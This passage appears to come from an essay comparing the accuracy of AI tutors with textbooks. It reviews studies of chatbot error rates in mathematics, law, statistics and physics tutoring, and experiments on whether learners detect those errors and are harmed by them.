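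Eedi's website sets short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 chatted online with a tutor instead. The website randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Students saw the same screen either way.

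The 17 human tutors, all qualified teachers, read every message that LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. LearnLM also had more help than most chatbots get. Its instructions contained the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind that answer and an explanation of the right one, so it did not have to work out the mathematics from scratch.

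LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 2,691 (74.4%) unchanged and altered the other 926, often by only a few words. They later reviewed the altered messages and found five factual errors (0.14% of all drafts) and nothing harmful.

One of the five drafts gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 while repeating back what the student had said, and the tutor changed it to 3. Another contained the Chinese characters for "triangle". A third asked for "three numbers" where there were two, and the other two misreported the answer the student had chosen. None of the five gave a false explanation of a mathematical idea. These messages would probably have puzzled most students rather than misled them.

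The 0.14% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the review covered only the drafts that tutors had changed and would have missed any error that a tutor approved without noticing. If the tutors caught only half of the errors, the true rate would be about 0.28%. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on just five errors. Even if the tutors caught every error, an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.3% could produce five by chance.

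The error rate also depends on the definition of an error. Tutors made about a third of their changes to improve "factual or contextual clarity", roughly 310 messages or 9% of all the drafts. In one example, LearnLM had drafted a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 would tell the student, and the tutor replaced it with one about how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question was less useful but not false. A stricter reviewer might have counted a few of these 310 messages as errors.

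The messages were also very short. LearnLM's instructions were to keep to one line where possible and ask one question at a time. A question such as "What's 2x − 10x?" contains almost no factual claims, while a ChatGPT response with seven or eight claims has many more chances to contain an error.

Students who chatted with a tutor did better than those who got a hint. The percentages below are adjusted for how well the students had done before the trial.

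| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on the retry or a later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of whether students learned something they could use elsewhere. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so LearnLM may have been no better than the human tutors. Its 10-point advantage over the hints is much more certain, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4 points.

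The comparison with hints is the most relevant to the argument about textbooks because it shows that a more accurate teaching source can still teach less. Prewritten hints, like a proofread textbook, can be almost free of errors, yet students learned less from them than from a tutor who could respond to what they wrote.

The tutors removed the five known errors before any student read them, so these results don't measure the effect of LearnLM's mistakes on students. A reader who commented on No More Marking's post about the trial also pointed out that a second reader checked LearnLM's messages but not the human tutors' own. On this view, Google and Eedi tested human tutoring with AI assistance, and we don't know how LearnLM would have done alone. They also didn't count the human tutors' errors, so we can't tell from the trial whether LearnLM was more accurate than a teacher.

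### Twelve errors a year

Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking was impressed by the 0.14%, which was lower than she had thought possible. But she also worked out what it would mean for a student who used such a tutor in every mathematics lesson. She assumed 50 messages a lesson, 5 lessons a week and 35 weeks a year:

> 50 × 5 × 35 = 8,750 messages a year
>
> 8,750 × 0.14% ≈ 12 errors a year

In its post, No More Marking argues that this is enough to worry about, partly because students who have caught the chatbot in a few mistakes may begin to doubt it when it is right. The errors could therefore do harm even if the students caught all twelve.

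Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the error rate and the number of messages. Allowing for chance, the error rate could be between 0.04% and 0.3%, which would mean about 4 to 26 errors in the same 8,750 messages. Fifty messages a lesson also looks high for a tutor that works like Eedi's. LearnLM drafted about 49 messages per student in the tutoring group over seven weeks, or 7 for each weekly session. It handled about half of the chats, so a student who always got LearnLM might have received around 14 messages in an hour. At that pace, five lessons a week would mean about 2,450 messages and 3 or 4 errors a year.

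A chatbot that taught a whole lesson, instead of stepping in after a student's mistake, could easily reach 50 messages. It would also have to explain new material without Eedi's bank of prepared answers and misconceptions, so its error rate might be higher than 0.14%. Christodoulou's estimate fairly illustrates how a small error rate adds up, but it applies the rate from a narrow, well-prepared task to a much broader one.

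Whether 12 errors is a lot also depends on how often teachers are wrong. Her post speculates that teachers make one error for every thousand things they say, which would mean about nine in 8,750 statements. But a student alone with a chatbot lacks the classmates who can often correct a teacher.

### AI tutors without a reviewer

Other researchers let the chatbot's messages go straight to students and looked for errors afterwards. They found far more errors, in other subjects and with older models.

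*GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (Alimardani and Jane, 2025) describes a test of SmartTest, a chatbot that used GPT-4, in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia in late 2023. The researchers wrote the questions and a guide to the answers, hid both in the chatbot's instructions, and told it to lead students towards the answer without revealing it. Tutors went over the correct answers with the class afterwards, so students could unlearn any mistakes.

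SmartTest gave at least one faulty response in 64 of 178 conversations, or 36%. The rate depended heavily on the task. In the first three rounds, students analysed a hypothetical crime, and 39.5% to 53.5% of conversations contained an error. In the last two rounds, SmartTest asked a series of short questions, and the rate fell to 26.9% and then to 6.3% in the final round, which had the simplest questions, with answers only a few words long.

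The researchers counted more things as errors than Google and Eedi did, including confusing feedback, failures to correct an incomplete answer, and cases in which SmartTest praised a wrong answer before stating the right one. This seems reasonable for a tutor, since a student who reads "Absolutely correct!" may stop reading. In one conversation, SmartTest asked about the sentence reduction for a guilty plea. The student typed "yay", apparently in response to earlier praise, and SmartTest congratulated the student on getting the answer right.

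Other errors came from gaps in the answer guide. The researchers had not specified that joint criminal enterprise, a rule that makes people liable for crimes they agree to commit together, comes from earlier court decisions, not legislation. When a student named the Crimes Act as the relevant law, SmartTest called this a good start, though a tutor who knew the subject would have seen the mistake without the guide.

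The two errors in the final round show how hard it is to test such a chatbot in advance. The correct answer was "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation". SmartTest rejected "deterrence" as too vague if a student gave it first, but accepted it from two students who had already answered "rehabilitation". Alimardani and Jane had tried many possible replies beforehand, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence".

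GPT-4 is now an old model, so the researchers later took five conversations in which it had done badly and repeated them with six models released in 2024 and early 2025, scoring each new reply out of 5. They concluded that newer models do not necessarily do better, though five of the six had higher average scores than GPT-4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each scored about 2 points higher, and only o1-mini did worse. But choosing conversations that GPT-4 had handled badly gave the other models an advantage, and five conversations are too few to estimate how much the 36% would fall for newer models.

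*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) is a larger audit of the same version of GPT-4 in a more controlled setting. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam. GPT-4 received the lecturers' correct solutions and wrote feedback on each student's answers. One of the researchers, who also graded the real exam, read all 2,389 feedback messages, and a colleague checked the ones marked as faulty. They found that 167 messages, or 7%, contained at least one error.

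GPT-4 made 137 of the errors in response to wrong answers (about 11% of that feedback) and 30 in response to correct answers (about 2.6%). So the students who most needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one, and they were presumably also the least able to notice.

Many of the errors were repeats. In one question, students had to read values from a new table, but GPT-4 kept using an old one, which led to 34 faulty messages. In another, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but in 30 messages GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. These two mistakes account for well over a third of the total. Thirteen of the 38 exam questions produced no errors. A lecturer who had read a few replies to each question could have found both problems before the exam and rewritten the instructions.

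Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that mostly annoy students from errors that could teach them something false. When students wrote that an extra euro of income goes with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays, GPT-4 told ten of them that they were wrong and that the answer was 30 cents. Most students would see that the two amounts are practically the same. But in eight messages, GPT-4 confused two kinds of variable. A first-year student could easily have believed these messages, because the explanations were fluent and students don't expect to be told false things in class.

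The lowest error rate without a reviewer comes from computer science. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that 589 people used in three courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. The assistant combined GPT-4 with a search of the instructors' course materials. The researchers read 200 randomly chosen conversations from each course. They judged 92.3% of the assistant's responses correct and helpful and 5.5% irrelevant or unhelpful, and found an error in 2.17%.

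The 2.17% figure represents 13 of 600 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. Several of the researchers also work for HiTA AI, which makes the assistant. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but it would be more convincing if someone outside the company had judged the responses.

Nearly half of the errors were miscalculations, and the rest were conceptual misunderstandings. In one example, the assistant set up a calculation correctly but got the last step wrong, giving 1.4657 × 10⁻³⁸ instead of 7.9552 × 10⁻³⁹. Few students would notice the error from the size of the number, but checking with a calculator would reveal it immediately. In another, the assistant misapplied the formula for the average time a computer takes to fetch data from its memory. When the data is not in the fast cache, the computer has already spent time looking there, so the formula must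 add the cache's access time to the main memory's access time. A student who had learned the wrong formula would not find this error by recalculating.

### Which rates can be compared

The table below lists these measurements. For AA-Omniscience, it shows the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly, not the published hallucination rate.

| Source | Error rate | Unit | Model | Date | Subject | Supervision |
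|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | 49% | Test questions | GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | Expert knowledge in 42 topics | None; no web search |
| Artificial Analysis | 22% | Test questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | Expert knowledge, harder set | None; no web search |
| Artificial Analysis | About 5% | Test questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Expert knowledge, harder set | None; no web search |
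| OpenAI | 4.5% | Claims | GPT-5 thinking | August 2025 | General ChatGPT use | None |
| OpenAI | 4.8% | Responses with a major error | GPT-5 thinking | August 2025 | General ChatGPT use | None |
| Aigazine | 0.8% | Claims | GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Prompts like those in ChatGPT | None |
| Aigazine | 5.8% | Responses with a major error | GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Prompts like those in ChatGPT | None |
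| LearnLM and Eedi | 0.14% | Drafted messages | LearnLM | May–June 2025 | School mathematics | Tutors reviewed every message first |
| Alimardani and Jane | 36% | Conversations | GPT-4 | Late 2023 | Criminal law | Tutors went over the answers afterwards |
| Herklotz and colleagues | 7% | Feedback messages | GPT-4 | January 2024 | Introductory statistics | None before students read it |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.17% | Responses | GPT-4 | Spring 2024 | Computer science | None before students read it |

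The two October 2026 results are directly comparable because both models answered the same questions and were graded the same way. The 49% for GPT-5 comes from the original, easier version of the test, so the improvement since then is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

Among the tutoring studies, the Munich and Colorado rates are the most comparable. Both are error rates per message, from early 2024, when GPT-4 answered university students using teaching materials and without a reviewer. The gap between 7% and 2.17% could come from a difference in subject or from the Munich study's broad definition of an error, which included anything likely to confuse a beginner.

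The 36% for SmartTest is about five times the 7% in Munich, although both used the same version of GPT-4. Much of that gap could come from the unit being counted. If a conversation contains ten messages from the chatbot and each has a 4.4% chance of being faulty, then 36% of conversations will contain at least one faulty message. By the same arithmetic, LearnLM's rate of 0.14% per message would mean an error in about 7% of lessons with 50 messages.

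Comparing LearnLM's error rate with the others is a poor way to measure progress in AI. LearnLM is a newer model, but it also had an easier task, sent shorter messages and was judged by a narrower definition of error. Its rate is evidence of what a well-prepared tutor can achieve in school mathematics, while the rates for law and statistics are evidence of how an older model performed on harder material. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4 in law and statistics, but none of these studies tested one in a classroom.

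Only the error rates per claim use the same unit as the rough estimate for the textbook *Science Insights*, in which perhaps 0.4% to 0.8% of statements contained a major error. GPT-5.2's 0.8% is at the top of that range, and GPT-5 thinking's 4.5% is well above it. But the textbook's reviewers listed major errors and omissions, while OpenAI also counted minor errors, and the textbook figure rests on a guess at the number of statements per page. On this evidence, a recent chatbot with web access could be about as accurate as a bad textbook from the 1990s, or considerably more accurate. Neither figure measures how many of the errors a student would notice.

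## Experiments on whether learners notice errors

People who used a chatbot to learn statistics reported only about 15% of its errors. Engineering students whose only task was to judge a chatbot's physics solutions rejected 92% of the wrong ones. Either figure alone would seem to settle whether learners can catch errors on their own, so the reason for the large difference matters.

### Learning statistics from a chatbot with planted errors

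In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues gave learners a better opportunity to check for errors than most students have. They built an introductory statistics chatbot, placed it in a Coursera-style online course, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic each learner was studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they wanted. They could open an online textbook or search the web at any time. Every response had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

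In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for participants whose chatbot made no errors.

The 15% counts reports, so it may miss participants who noticed an error without pressing the button. But the practice results limit how many could have noticed and recovered. If half of the participants had noticed the errors and then done as well as the error-free group, the average would have been at least 30% to 33%, even if everyone else had got every problem wrong. The actual average was lower. Others may have suspected an error without finding the right answer, which would have protected them from a false belief but not helped them solve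 the problem.

The fall in accuracy is so large partly because the researchers aimed the errors at what the learners were practising, so it doesn't show that a chatbot with a few errors would halve a student's mark for the whole course. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning its groups were not formed purely by random assignment, although a gap of 30 points or more would be hard to explain by differences between the groups alone. Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also reduced self-efficacy, the learners' confidence in their own ability, possibly because a student who keeps failing with a wrong rule can't tell that the rule is at fault.

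Surveys and interviews showed why so few participants checked the chatbot's answers. Many looked something up only if the chatbot contradicted what they already knew. This saves an expert a lot of time, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a contradiction, or may hold the same false belief. Others were new to statistics and assumed the chatbot knew better, especially since it sounded eloquent and confident. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported more of its errors.

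The errors affected some learners more than others. People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy fell more among women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics. An average detection rate can therefore hide much more vulnerable groups, and learners who catch as many errors as others may still be harmed more by the ones they miss.

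Tiffany Li suggests keeping such a chatbot out of the first lessons on a topic and introducing it later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. Its users could then catch more of its mistakes. But beginners, including those with no tutor, would have to do without it, and they may have the most to gain from being able to ask questions.

### Shorter answers and constant doubt

If learners trust a chatbot because it is eloquent and confident, its designers could make it less so. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports another quasi-experiment, which tried two ways of doing this.

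With a version of the chatbot that gave shorter answers, learners became better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, presumably because a faulty step is easier to see with less text around it. They did not consult other sources more often. Shorter answers therefore seem to help only with errors that a reader can find by thinking about the answer, and not with errors such as a false definition that contains no logical flaw.

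The other version always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that designers need to keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot. Expressing uncertainty about every answer doesn't show learners which ones are wrong, so they can only trust all of them less, including the correct ones. Warnings attached only to doubtful answers would be much more useful, but the chatbot would have to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

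### Engineering students judging physics solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, found much better detection at Duke University. To collect errors for their survey, they first gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 questions from two standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics. They gave it a screenshot of each question 100 separate times and allowed it to reply only with the letter of an option. It was right 76.25% of the time on 20 questions about mechanics and 57.12% of the time on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism.

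These averages combine questions that GPT-5.1 nearly always got right with others that it nearly always got wrong. It answered 11 of the 20 mechanics questions correctly in all 100 attempts. It never answered three of them correctly, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option every time, so a student who checked the answer by asking again would have got the same wrong answer. The scores may partly reflect how well the model read diagrams in screenshots, and newer models may do better, so they are a poor guide to how often a student would meet such errors today.

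For the survey, 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course each saw four of the questions. Each question came with a GPT-5.1 solution that chose an option and briefly explained why. Without using AI tools, the students decided whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
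|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

The students wrongly accepted an incorrect solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and wrongly rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). They caught nearly all of the errors, and their more common mistake was rejecting correct solutions. Deutsch and Oca's wording does not always match these counts. In one passage they describe the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, and they conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions.

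The study was small, and 12 of the 16 false alarms came from a single question, so the 21% could change a lot with different questions. Most of the students' confidence ratings were high whether their judgements were good or bad, so the ratings did little to distinguish the two.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often had lower detection accuracy, with a correlation of −0.36. The accuracy score counted correct judgements on all four questions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have missed more errors or rejected more correct solutions, so the correlation does not show whether they were too credulous or too suspicious.

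### Why one group caught 15% and the other 92%

The Duke students were judging solutions, while the statistics learners were trying to learn from them. Someone who has to mark a solution as right or wrong must consider that it might be wrong, but someone stuck on a practice problem reads the same solution as help. A reader's purpose affects even whether they notice misspellings. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, readers spotted misspellings about 10 percentage points less often when told to understand the text than when told to look for errors.

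A 10-point difference is far smaller than the gap between 15% and 92%, so the task probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Knowledge probably matters a great deal too. Unlike a misspelling, a force pointing the wrong way is an error that readers need some physics to notice. The Duke students had studied or were studying the subject, and the questions tested its basic ideas. The statistics learners were working on an introductory topic, and many judged the chatbot by whatever they already knew.

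The errors also differed. At Duke, each wrong solution led to a wrong answer option, and students could see the other options, so a student who could solve the problem only had to compare letters. Half of the solutions were wrong, so a student who suspected an error was often right. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Ordinary chatbot use looks more like the statistics course than the survey. *Your Students Don’t Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 12,650 messages in 500 conversations from four courses that had set up AI tutors. Teachers had designed the tutors for sustained discussion, but students mainly used them to get answers. They turned to optional tutors near deadlines, and when the tutor was part of the course, they asked for solutions to assignment questions word for word. Students who want an answer before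 a deadline have little reason to begin by doubting what the chatbot tells them.

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students reported noticing invented references and false facts, which they could look up, but they tended to miss faulty reasoning in unfamiliar subjects. Students can report only the errors they eventually noticed, so a survey like this will always overstate how often they detect errors.

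### False alarms when errors are rare

The Duke students' 21% false-alarm rate may seem a reasonable price for catching 92% of the errors. Whether it is depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Take the 0.14% error rate from the supervised mathematics trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, and suppose that a student reads 1,000 such messages and judges them as well as the Duke students did:

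> wrong messages: 1,000 × 0.14% = 1.4, of which the student catches 1.4 × 92.1% ≈ 1.3
>
> correct messages: 998.6, of which the student rejects 998.6 × 21.1% ≈ 210

The student would reject about 210 correct messages to catch one or two wrong ones. The next table repeats the calculation for two higher error rates, 7% (the share of GPT-4's feedback messages that were faulty in the Munich statistics exam) and 50% (the share of solutions that were wrong in the Duke survey).

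| Error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 messages | Errors missed | Correct messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 1.3 | 0.1 | 210 |
| 7% | 64 | 6 | 196 |
| 50% | 461 | 39 | 105 |

At these detection and false-alarm rates, nearly one message in five would have to be wrong before a learner's rejection was more likely to be right than mistaken. The advice to be suspicious of everything therefore becomes less useful as chatbots make fewer errors.

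This is only an illustration. The 0.14% comes from one-line messages about school mathematics, which are much simpler than a physics solution. People who found the chatbot nearly always right would probably reject far fewer correct messages, but they might also catch fewer than 92% of the errors.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what a student does after becoming suspicious. If checking takes ten seconds with a calculator, 210 false alarms over 1,000 messages take 35 minutes, which may be useful practice. If the student disbelieves the messages without checking, they lose 210 pieces of correct teaching.

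### Primary pupils and a robot that was often wrong

Helal, Holthaus and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with 77 children aged about 7 to 11 at a school in Hatfield, England (*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*). They had the older model GPT-3.5 answer 29 questions from the Year 3 mathematics curriculum, and 13 of its replies contained a mistake. In each session, children saw 20 of the questions, ten with correct replies and ten with incorrect ones. For each question, they wrote down their own answer, heard Pepper, a humanoid robot, give the reply, and rated it by choosing one of five faces.

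The children rejected 72% of the wrong answers, which is impressive at that age. They also rejected 130 of the 781 correct ones (17%). What they did depended heavily on whether they had solved the question themselves:

| | Child had the right answer | Child had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot's wrong answer | 81% (176 of 217) | 64% (156 of 243) |
| Rejected the robot's correct answer | 4% (22 of 533) | 44% (108 of 248) |

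Children who had solved the question judged the robot's answers well. Children who had not solved it also rejected most of the wrong answers, but they rejected nearly half of the correct ones too. The simplest explanation is that the children compared the robot's answer with their own and rejected it if the two differed. This method works very well for children who can already answer the question but poorly for those who need the tutor.

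Comparing final answers also fails to catch errors when the robot gives the right answer but explains it wrongly. This was the problem in most of its partly correct replies. Children who had the right answer rated 109 of 177 such replies (62%) as correct. The same check would miss the error in the textbook that gave the right figure for the Moon's gravity but the wrong reason for it.

Older children did not do significantly better, perhaps because all of them answered Year 3 questions. Helal and colleagues report that girls were correct significantly more often than boys. In their counts, the two groups rejected wrong answers at almost the same rate (72% and 73%), but girls rejected 10% of the correct answers and boys 22%.

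The sessions gave the children unusually good reason to doubt the robot. Whenever it was wrong, it apologised and read out the correct answer, so the children soon learned that mistakes were common. They also sat in groups of up to 20 and may have influenced one another. A current chatbot would probably get very few Year 3 questions wrong, so children would have much less reason to doubt it.

### Telling students that the tutor can be wrong

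Most chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a notice in autumn 2025 with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving pairs of equations with help from Maddox, a cartoon fox. A randomly chosen group read three times that "Maddox can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others were told only to read his messages carefully.

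Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, an average of 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for those who did not see it. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups, and pupils who saw the warning did not spend significantly more time on each step. Cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the researchers could not report whether the warning affected learning.

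Maddox followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, and made no mistakes. This let the researchers isolate the effect of the warning, but it left pupils no errors to catch. It's also unclear why they asked for the extra hints. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have doubted a message and wanted another to clarify it, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty. But asking Maddox for another hint is an odd way to check whether the first was right, and pupils sometimes request hints to avoid doing the work.

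A warning had limited success with a tutor that really was unreliable. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 23 German children aged 9 to 13 worked on small programs in Scratch, a visual programming language, while a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash watched their screens and talked to them. In a pilot without children, 15% of the tutor's turns had contained a factual error, so the researchers kept a teacher in the room and showed the children a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. The teacher also encouraged them to question anything doubtful.

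In the classroom, the tutor failed to address the error in 61.5% of the 603 turns in which the child's program contained one. Yet after about 45 minutes with it, nine of the 23 children (39%) said they trusted its answers to always be correct. The study had no group that wasn't shown the warning video, so more children might have trusted the tutor without the video. But when the tutor overlooks a mistake, it says nothing false that a child could catch, and the child is left with a program that doesn't work and no explanation.

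### Errors in print

Readers miss errors in print as well, even when they know the facts. The best-known demonstration is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark in the Bible. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that people in Erickson and Mattson's original study fell for 52.3% of such questions, even though they knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable.

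The illusion depends on the false detail being similar to the true one. It disappeared when the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon. It also weakened when they turned the question into a statement, put the false name at the beginning and asked whether the statement was true, though people still missed 26.5% of the errors. That version is probably the closest to a false sentence in a textbook, except that textbook readers aren't asked whether each sentence is true.

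Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people to test whether the illusion is just politeness or laziness. They asked people 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted, and always let them mark a question as unanswerable. In the first experiment, people answered 49% of the distorted questions as if they were sound and correctly marked only 39% as unanswerable. They also marked 11% of the sound questions as unanswerable, so false alarms occur in print too.

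The second experiment checked what people knew by asking them directly, for example, which biblical figure took the animals onto the Ark. Excluding the questions where people lacked the knowledge reduced the illusion only from 54% to 52%. In the third experiment, some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for 40% of the distorted questions, while the unpaid group fell for 48%. A small bonus, like the one for the statistics learners, probably can't do much more than that.

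This qualifies the advice to use a chatbot only in subjects one already knows. Catching many errors requires knowledge, but readers must also recall it at the right moment, and a nearly correct sentence gives them little reason to. Experts fall for the illusion less often, as do people who read the question in a form that is harder to process. Chatbot prose is usually very smooth, as is the prose in good textbooks.

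Readers also miss contradictions within a text, which they could catch without outside knowledge. *Validation of illustrated texts* reports three experiments in which detection rates were consistently low, even under conditions designed to make readers monitor what they read. Adding pictures did not help when the contradiction was already evident in the text. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* reviews evidence that children often miss contradictions in stories, possibly because they no longer have the earlier passage in mind when they reach the contradiction.

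So the forum's defenders are right that people did not read textbooks with perfect vigilance before chatbots. But we can't conclude that print is safer from the detection rates of roughly 40% for distorted trivia questions and 15% for the statistics chatbot, because the subjects, errors and tasks were all different.

### The same error in an article and in a chatbot

A fair comparison would put the same errors in a textbook and in a working chatbot, assign students to one or the other at random, and count how many errors they noticed. No experiment appears to have done this. Two have come fairly close by showing people identical text in different formats and asking how credible it was.

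In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) showed 1,222 adults short answers to general questions, such as how many people died on the Titanic. Some people read the answers on a page that looked like Wikipedia, some watched a video of ChatGPT typing the same answers, and others heard them from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The answers on half of the topics contained false facts or contradictions. One answer correctly advised people to make loud noises if they met a wolf, but gave the false reason that the wolf would then not notice them.

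In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them on the encyclopaedia page. They were also worse at this with ChatGPT than with the encyclopaedia in the second experiment, but the difference was not significant in the first. Removing the brand names made no difference. People rated encyclopaedias in general as more trustworthy than chatbots, so a higher opinion of ChatGPT does not explain the problem.

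*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a clearer difference with 405 Polish-speaking participants. Everyone read two true health texts and two false ones, one of which promoted drinking or applying one's own urine as a treatment. The texts appeared as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and participants rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

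| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true texts, but they found the false ones more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and most credible in a forum post. This supports the worry about chatbots if a student would otherwise read an article, but favours the chatbot if the student would otherwise ask strangers on a forum. The forum post had an advantage because its author's username suggested medical expertise, while the article came with a photograph and sharing buttons. The results therefore apply to the formats as a whole, not to the effect of conversation alone.

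In both studies, someone else chose the text, and people rated it instead of learning from it. A difference of 0.4 points on a credibility scale can't be converted into a detection rate, and even in the ChatGPT format, the average rating of the false texts was below the midpoint. Real conversation could also change the result in either direction. A student can ask a chatbot, unlike a textbook, to explain a suspicious claim, but the reply may make the error more convincing.

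## Experiments on whether errors harm learning

A student who does not notice an error does not necessarily learn it. In the online statistics course with planted errors, accuracy on the practice problems fell by more than half, but these learners still had the faulty chatbot in front of them. To find out whether errors harm learning, researchers have to test what people know or can do without the source. Their results seem to conflict. Learners whose feedback on mathematics problems was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback. But readers of short stories picked up false answers to questions they had answered correctly two weeks earlier.

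### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups on an online mathematics platform. Everyone worked through twelve problems covering three learning objectives. Three groups received language-model feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the fourth received no feedback. To measure learning, the researchers asked two questions per lesson and repeated them afterwards.

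Before the newer experiment, which put errors into the AI help, two members of the team had evidence that correct AI help works. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that adults who could see ChatGPT's worked solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for adults without help. ChatGPT had originally got about a third of its solutions wrong, but KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* reports that the researchers removed the wrong answers before anyone saw them.

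Learners improved significantly whether the feedback was always right or always wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. Learners who saw only wrong feedback also took longer than those without feedback and were more confused.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and spent more time on the feedback, which may have made them think harder about the mathematics. Learners did judge the feedback less accurate when it contained more errors, which fits this explanation. But learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback, and they did not benefit from it significantly more than others. If noticing errors produced the learning, we might expect those who noticed more to gain more, although learners who already scored well had less room to improve.

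The result for the group whose feedback was wrong half of the time is harder to explain. These learners received correct feedback on some problems and had errors to notice on others, yet the researchers report no significant gain. Perhaps constant errors are easier to deal with than occasional ones, because a learner who finds every message wrong can stop relying on the feedback, while one who finds half of the messages wrong has to judge each one.

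The odd result may also be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 63 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The half-wrong group may have learned nearly as much as the others and just missed the threshold for significance.

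The study's abstract is also inconsistent about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the group that received only wrong feedback rated it more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, but according to another, ratings fell as errors increased. These can't both be right, so the ratings don't help explain the results.

The gains are also hard to interpret because learners answered the same two questions before and after. They could have remembered how to answer those questions without being able to solve a new one, or picked up a false rule that neither question tested. Having time to reconsider the questions may also have improved their answers, though it can't alone explain why the other learners did better than the group without feedback, which had the same opportunity.

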